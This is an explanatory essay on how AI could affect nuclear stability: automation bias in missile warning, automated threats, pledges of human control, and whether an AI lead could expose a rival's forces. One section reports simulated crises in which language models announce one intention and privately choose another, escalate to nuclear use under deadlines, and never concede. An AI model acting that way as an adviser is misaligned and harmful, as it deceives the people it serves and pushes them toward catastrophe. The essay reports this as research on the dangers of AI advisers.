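Reducing false alarms could also have a drawback. In Barrett and colleagues' model, cutting alarms reduces the risk of war by less than one would expect, because a shorter record of harmless alarms gives less reason to think that officers will dismiss the next one. This effect comes from their statistical method, but something similar could happen in a command centre. If software filtered out nearly all harmless alarms, officers would have less practice at doubting the ones that remained.

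Horowitz expects that recognizing a launch faster will give leaders more time to think carefully. Chambers and colleagues would also use better displays and earlier warning of an enemy's preparations, so that officials could start discussing their options before any missile was launched. This extra time is valuable even if the final decision still takes only a few minutes.

### Trusting the machine too much

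Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement when one's own would be better. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored instruments without an automated aid did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also attributes friendly-fire deaths in 2003 partly to misplaced confidence in how the Patriot air defence system identified aircraft.

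In a warning centre, this bias could remove the protection of a human check. Suppose the software is as accurate as the single sensor in the earlier example, and an officer independently rejects nine out of ten of its false alarms while passing on 99 per cent of real attacks. An alarm the officer passes on then has about a 50 per cent chance of being real. If the officer instead approves everything the software reports, the chance is 9 per cent, the same as without the check, but the president receives the alarm with an officer's endorsement.

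Horowitz expects trust in AI to pass through three stages. At first, people trust a new system too much. After some accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves, and may ignore a correct report that a warning is false. With experience, their trust comes to match what the system can do. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, so training may help.

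Nuclear warning may never fully reach the third stage. Officers see many false alarms and can learn how often the software produces them, but they never see a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how often it would miss one. Horowitz suggests that a little distrust of a good system could help guard against automation bias here.

AI could also shorten decision time by making conventional war faster. Leaders who fear losing a war, or their command system, within hours might plan to launch on warning or give local commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks governments have good reasons to resist this, since they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation. He also argues that a state confident it can retaliate has less reason to take risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may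 find automation more tempting.

Horowitz describes this as a theory and says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. Russia fits it only partly, because it has worked on an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, despite having a very large arsenal. Horowitz attributes the torpedo project to the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. He says authoritarian leaders may also welcome automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

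For now, the US military seems to be giving nuclear uses of AI little priority. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say these uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. This is their informed judgement, and they offer no data on secret programmes. Ordinary intelligence software can still affect a nuclear decision. If it makes an enemy's troop movements look more threatening, leaders will already think an attack is more likely when an alarm comes.

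### Automated threats

A state might also automate a launch to frighten others. A threat of nuclear attack is normally hard to believe if the target can retaliate, as in Powell's model, but it may be more believable if a machine would carry it out regardless.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested how British members of parliament and the general public respond to automated nuclear threats. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

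The participants included members of parliament, which makes the result more relevant to real decisions than most surveys are. But they faced no danger, and they knew from the scenario that the threat was automated. A real government would have to rely on Russia's claim that it was, knowing that Russia could secretly switch the system off. The experiment therefore shows that automation could strengthen a threat if others believe the threat is automated, but not how a state would convince them.

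The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, could send launch orders directly to missiles if an attack killed the leadership. Podvig found that in the 1980s officials discussed adding a mode that would retaliate automatically. In a dangerous period, they would have notified the enemy and then activated it. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. A backup that can deliver a human order after an attack on the capital may make a crisis safer, because leaders have less reason to launch before they are sure they are under attack.

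### Crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes simulated crises in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games over 329 turns in total. Nine games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident.

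Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. In open-ended games it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to every other model it played. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight against other models. Its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond an explicit threat of all-out nuclear attack. Claude escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game. It won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six with a deadline, partly because it mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness.

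The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose one of the eight options for making a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

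The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the different stories. A side that was behind at the final turn would lose, which gave it a reason to gamble before then. Unlike a missile warning, the deadlines did not give the models less time to think. The games therefore resemble a losing war more than an alarm that a president has three minutes to judge. In the earlier $F/S$ threshold, a deadline like this raises $P$, the loss from carrying on without an attack.

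The results are weak evidence about how human leaders would behave. The models had no country or family to lose, and human leaders in real crises have often made concessions. Payne mentions a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in his games are also no longer the most capable.

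The games are more useful as evidence of the danger of using such models as advisers. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, but the same model recommended nuclear strikes when it was about to lose. Tests of an AI adviser would have to include the kind of pressure that would make leaders most likely to consult it.

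### Promises of human control

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. In its nuclear policy review that year, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ...". In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this agreement a valuable first step.

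Horowitz sees the agreement between Biden and Xi as evidence that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international group of experts, has gone further and proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

The promises made so far would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself. Most barely address software that interprets warnings, ranks targets or advises a leader. The American wording is broader because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order. But an officer who has 30 seconds to approve an alarm and always trusts the software would still satisfy a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

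Other states also cannot easily check whether a government is keeping a promise of human control, since they cannot inspect its command software. Horowitz suggests starting with looser measures, such as sharing information about accidents with autonomous systems, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for incidents at sea. He expects the states least sure they could retaliate to be the least willing to sign such a commitment, because they have the most to fear from an attack on their leaders.

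## Whether a large AI lead could expose every force at once

Most forecasts of AI's effect on nuclear forces treat silos, mobile launchers and submarines separately, and expect modest gains against each. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state far ahead in AI could expose all three within a few years and disarm its rival. Critics mostly accept that AI will improve the attacker's tools, but doubt that every part of such an attack would work on the same day.

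### From cheaper engineering to a first strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time: keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the reluctance of the attacker's own leaders to use nuclear weapons. He thinks that none of these is physically impossible and that the expense has protected deterrence so far.

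He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will do most of the engineering and office work that makes military hardware expensive, which could cut the hardware's cost to about a tenth. The leading state could then afford dense satellite constellations, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors. Its rival's costs would stay the same, so the rival could not keep up by building more missiles.

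His example is a missile that costs \$1 million and an interceptor that costs \$10 million. At those prices, the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the interceptor's price to \$100,000, the side building interceptors would win. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal, and a defence usually needs more than one interceptor per missile.

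Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth of the original total, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets to between a fifth and a third of its current level. Pimpale argues that much of the manufacturing cost is engineering too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over \$100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

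The reply works better for small projects than for large ones. A state that builds 50,000 identical interceptors pays for the design once, so free research would save little on each. Mass production would make them cheaper, but it could make the rival's missiles cheaper too.

### The chance of missing nothing

Suppose an attacker has a chance $p$ of finding and destroying each of $n$ weapons. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

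$$P = p^n.$$

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 submarines | All of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers | Average survivors out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 0 | 11 |
| 99% | 90% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon will still probably face retaliation from a force of 110. China has a combined total of 481 missile submarines, long-range mobile launchers and silos. The same attacker would have a below 1 per cent chance of destroying them all, and about five would survive on average.

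Independence is a strong assumption, and an AI lead would make it less plausible, because the same software improvement might expose every launcher and a single trick might hide them all. In an extreme case, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of seeing through the victim's camouflage everywhere and a 1 per cent chance of seeing through it nowhere. Each weapon still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and an average of 1.1 still survive. But the chance of destroying all 110 rises from 33 to 99 per cent, and there is now a 1 per cent chance that all of them survive.

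A less extreme case might be more realistic. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's methods work as planned and destroy each weapon with 99.9 per cent probability, and a 10 per cent chance that the victim has an unknown countermeasure that cuts this probability to 50 per cent. The attacker then destroys every weapon about 81 per cent of the time, but one time in ten it faces about 55 surviving weapons.

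Shared causes therefore make Pimpale's argument stronger than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. They also make the risk of attacking harder to assess, because the attacker has to estimate the chance of a countermeasure it doesn't know about.

### Missile defence for the survivors

An attacker with good missile defences could tolerate missing a few weapons. In a longer blog post on the same argument, pimpale treats this as the reason the whole plan is workable. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is sceptical of either a first strike or missile defence alone, but considers combining them plausible.

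The blog post assumes the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Glaser and Fetter assumed 30 per cent. The table shows what happens if the United States fires all 44 and divides them as evenly as possible among the incoming warheads. It assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that there are no decoys.

| Warheads fired in retaliation | Chance that none gets through, at 55% | At 30% | Average number that get through, at 55% | At 30% |
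|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% | 80% | almost 0 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 49% | 2% | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 | 18 |

Even the present system could probably stop five warheads under these assumptions. If twelve were launched, about as many as one Chinese submarine could add, there would be at least an even chance of one getting through. If each of five warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, the chance of stopping all five would fall from over 99 per cent to about 3 per cent, even at the higher success rate.

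Missile defence therefore helps most when the first strike has nearly succeeded. It can intercept a few missiles left by scattered misses, but it would be of little use if a shared countermeasure had saved 55.

President Trump announced a large expansion of US air and missile defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the missile defences under discussion could cost about \$3.5 trillion over 20 years. They might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal of Russia's size.

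The blog post's scenario has about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, built more cheaply with AI. Most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 soon after launch would take more than 1,600 of them, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could handle about 60 such missiles fired together from one area. Stopping a missile that climbs faster takes many times more interceptors. If it took five times as many, the constellation could handle about 12.

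That many interceptors might be enough against the retaliation that followed a successful first strike, but they would be far too few against a full Chinese or Russian launch. A rival that saw them being deployed could reasonably conclude that they would be most useful to a state that struck first. Kent's "sinkhole" described this problem. The rival would also have time to respond, since even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome was three years.

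Defences can also help the potential victim. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a Russian system designed to make incoming warheads explode slightly too far from a silo to destroy it. Such a system only has to protect a small, known area, and it makes retaliation more certain.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they accepted that software can combine faint clues from thousands of sensors. But it cannot make seawater transparent to radar, and the targeted country would meanwhile be changing its behaviour.

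Many of the possible countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster without having AI as good as the attacker's. Destroying the government may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed.

Testing is a harder problem for the attacker. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, engineers need about 300 successful tests in a row. They can test a sensor or an interceptor that often, but a state cannot practise an attack on another's whole nuclear force even once. It can simulate one, but the simulation will omit any countermeasure its intelligence agencies have missed.

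Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had detected every deception, and risk the country on that belief. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That is a single case, but it shows that leaders may decline to use an advantage.

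Pimpale's blog post partly answers this by arguing that some governments would accept some retaliation. A government already at war, or an authoritarian one, might risk losing a city or two. In a comment below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author makes the related point that leaders whose factories run without workers may have less reason to protect their population. Such leaders would have less to lose by striking first and would not need a perfect attack.

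Pimpale also expects that the accurate, low-fallout weapons Lieber and Press described would make an attack easier to contemplate, because it would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. His estimate assumes that the attack works. If it fails and the victim retaliates against cities, the number of deaths depends mainly on how many missiles survived.

### Software that hides

Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could help the hiding side at least as much as the searching side. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) gives an early version of the argument and predicts "fog of war machines", software that plans what false evidence to show an enemy. For example, a military could add signs of forgery to its genuine radio messages so that an enemy's software could not learn to tell real messages from fake ones.

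Geist co-wrote a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which includes hiding versus finding among the four. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Geist and the other researchers expect AI to direct swarms of decoys, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

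The report gives two reasons why even a superintelligent searcher could fail. The first is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because planning delivery routes is also NP-hard and companies do it well enough. But an attacker that needs to find every launcher has less use for an answer that is good enough, and a clever hider can try to create the hardest cases.

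The second reason is that software cannot analyse information it does not have. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys that look identical to every sensor. However good the software is, each object has a 10 per cent chance of being real. The attacker therefore has to strike all 1,000 to be sure of hitting every launcher.

Imperfect decoys are much less effective. Suppose a telltale sign appears in 60 per cent of pictures of real launchers and 40 per cent of pictures of decoys. Software would need about 84 independent pictures of a real launcher, on average, to identify it as real with 99 per cent confidence. A dense satellite constellation could collect those in a few days, unless the launchers and decoys went into a tunnel and came out in a different order.

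Geist's argument therefore applies best to a state that only gets better at analysing the data it already collects. It is weaker for Pimpale's leading state, which could also build new kinds of sensor and might measure something the decoys' designers had not thought to copy. Even so, the hider has the easier task, because it only has to save a few weapons or persuade the attacker that a few might survive.

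### Who adapts faster

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage, and how fast its rivals can respond. If the leader is faster, its rivals are vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this a real possibility if AI improves very suddenly, though they expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt new technology than laboratories take to invent it.

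Pimpale's main reply to the critics is that the attacker's better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the victim could invent the next. The blog post estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what it needed.

The same post puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would match the AI that started the American programme long before the programme was finished. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on the lead growing. He thinks it might, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. But he concedes that research eventually has to wait for physical experiments, which AI cannot speed up indefinitely.

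The attacker also has to choose between large gains and secret ones. Other states would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors, and would have years to respond. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could keep secret an improvement in how it analyzes pictures it already collects. But better analysis can reveal only what those pictures show.

The danger also depends on which country is targeted. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use each year that it remained safe to make its forces harder to destroy. Russia has a much larger arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so extra time would help it less. According to the essay, a stronger rival might wear Russia down economically without attacking it. The smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed, because a modest defence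 could stop most of the weapons that survived a first strike. These judgements could change if China supplied advanced AI to Russia or North Korea.

History offers some support to both sides. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes that the Soviet nuclear force was small and vulnerable in 1962, but by the end of the decade it roughly matched the American force in size and was much harder to destroy. Yet the Soviet Union fell far behind in military satellites, and the American advantage under the sea began to shrink only at the very end of the Cold War. A rival with great resources and strong reasons to adapt can evidently stay behind for decades. Long still calls the competition "hardly futile", and says scholars know little about why it went as it did.

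Paul Bracken thinks no technical advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026), he writes that AI can now track moving targets by combining many sources, and he compares this to an insurance company learning a driver's habits from a phone app. The comparison makes tracking look easier than it would be for missile crews, because drivers install the app to get a discount, while a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind.

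If Bracken is right that such methods spread quickly, both states may end up exposed. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) considers a future in which sensors and data analysis can locate both mobile missiles and submarines, so that no state can be sure of retaliating. A crisis could then be more dangerous than one between a strong state and a weak one, because each side would have a reason to strike first. The article suggests that states could strengthen their deterrents, rely more on defences or negotiate to protect each other's ability to retaliate.

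### When suspicion is enough

A state may react to a rival's AI long before that AI can find the state's nuclear forces. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought automation was more likely to "be seen to enable" better attacks on nuclear forces than to actually enable them.

Geist and Lohn reached a similar conclusion from three 2017 RAND workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Some participants thought the data too poor and the problem too complex for AI to find every launcher, others expected AI to upset the nuclear balance, and a third group expected the targets to trick it. Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Even a modest improvement in combining data could make a state feel much less secure, and a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that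 works.

A rival's chance of destroying all of a state's forces can be far too low to justify a first strike and still make that state more willing to launch on warning. In the earlier example, a state with well-hidden forces had to be 95 per cent sure that an attack was under way before launching. The threshold was 50 per cent for a state that waiting would harm as much as a mistaken launch. If a state with well-hidden forces comes to see a one-in-five chance that its rival can track them all, its threshold falls from 95 to about 81 per cent, even though the rival would be reckless to attack at those odds.

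Russia may already have reacted in this way. Geist and Lohn believe that it invested again in large silo missiles, and planned to fire them during an attack, because it feared for its mobile missiles. The new missiles are real, but the change in launch plans is less certain, since Podvig thinks Russia would probably still wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching.

The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI provided a new capability, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely. Later, the system may become reliable, or its limits may become well known. A potential victim might also regain confidence if it believed it could fool the attacker's software, but an attacker that believed it could fool the victim's warning software might become more willing to strike.

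Pimpale expects some of the damage to come before any new system is finished, because states that believe they are falling behind may expand their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions, or try to sabotage the leader's AI industry. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could even tempt a state into a preventive strike.

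A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, arguing that only its rival would gain, but the leader would also gain if the treaty kept a frightened rival from putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Geist and Lohn suggest a narrower agreement to keep weapons at a distance from each other's launchers. Even an attacker with excellent tracking would want weapons based nearby to shorten their flight time, and states could check where weapons are based far more easily than they could inspect each other's software.
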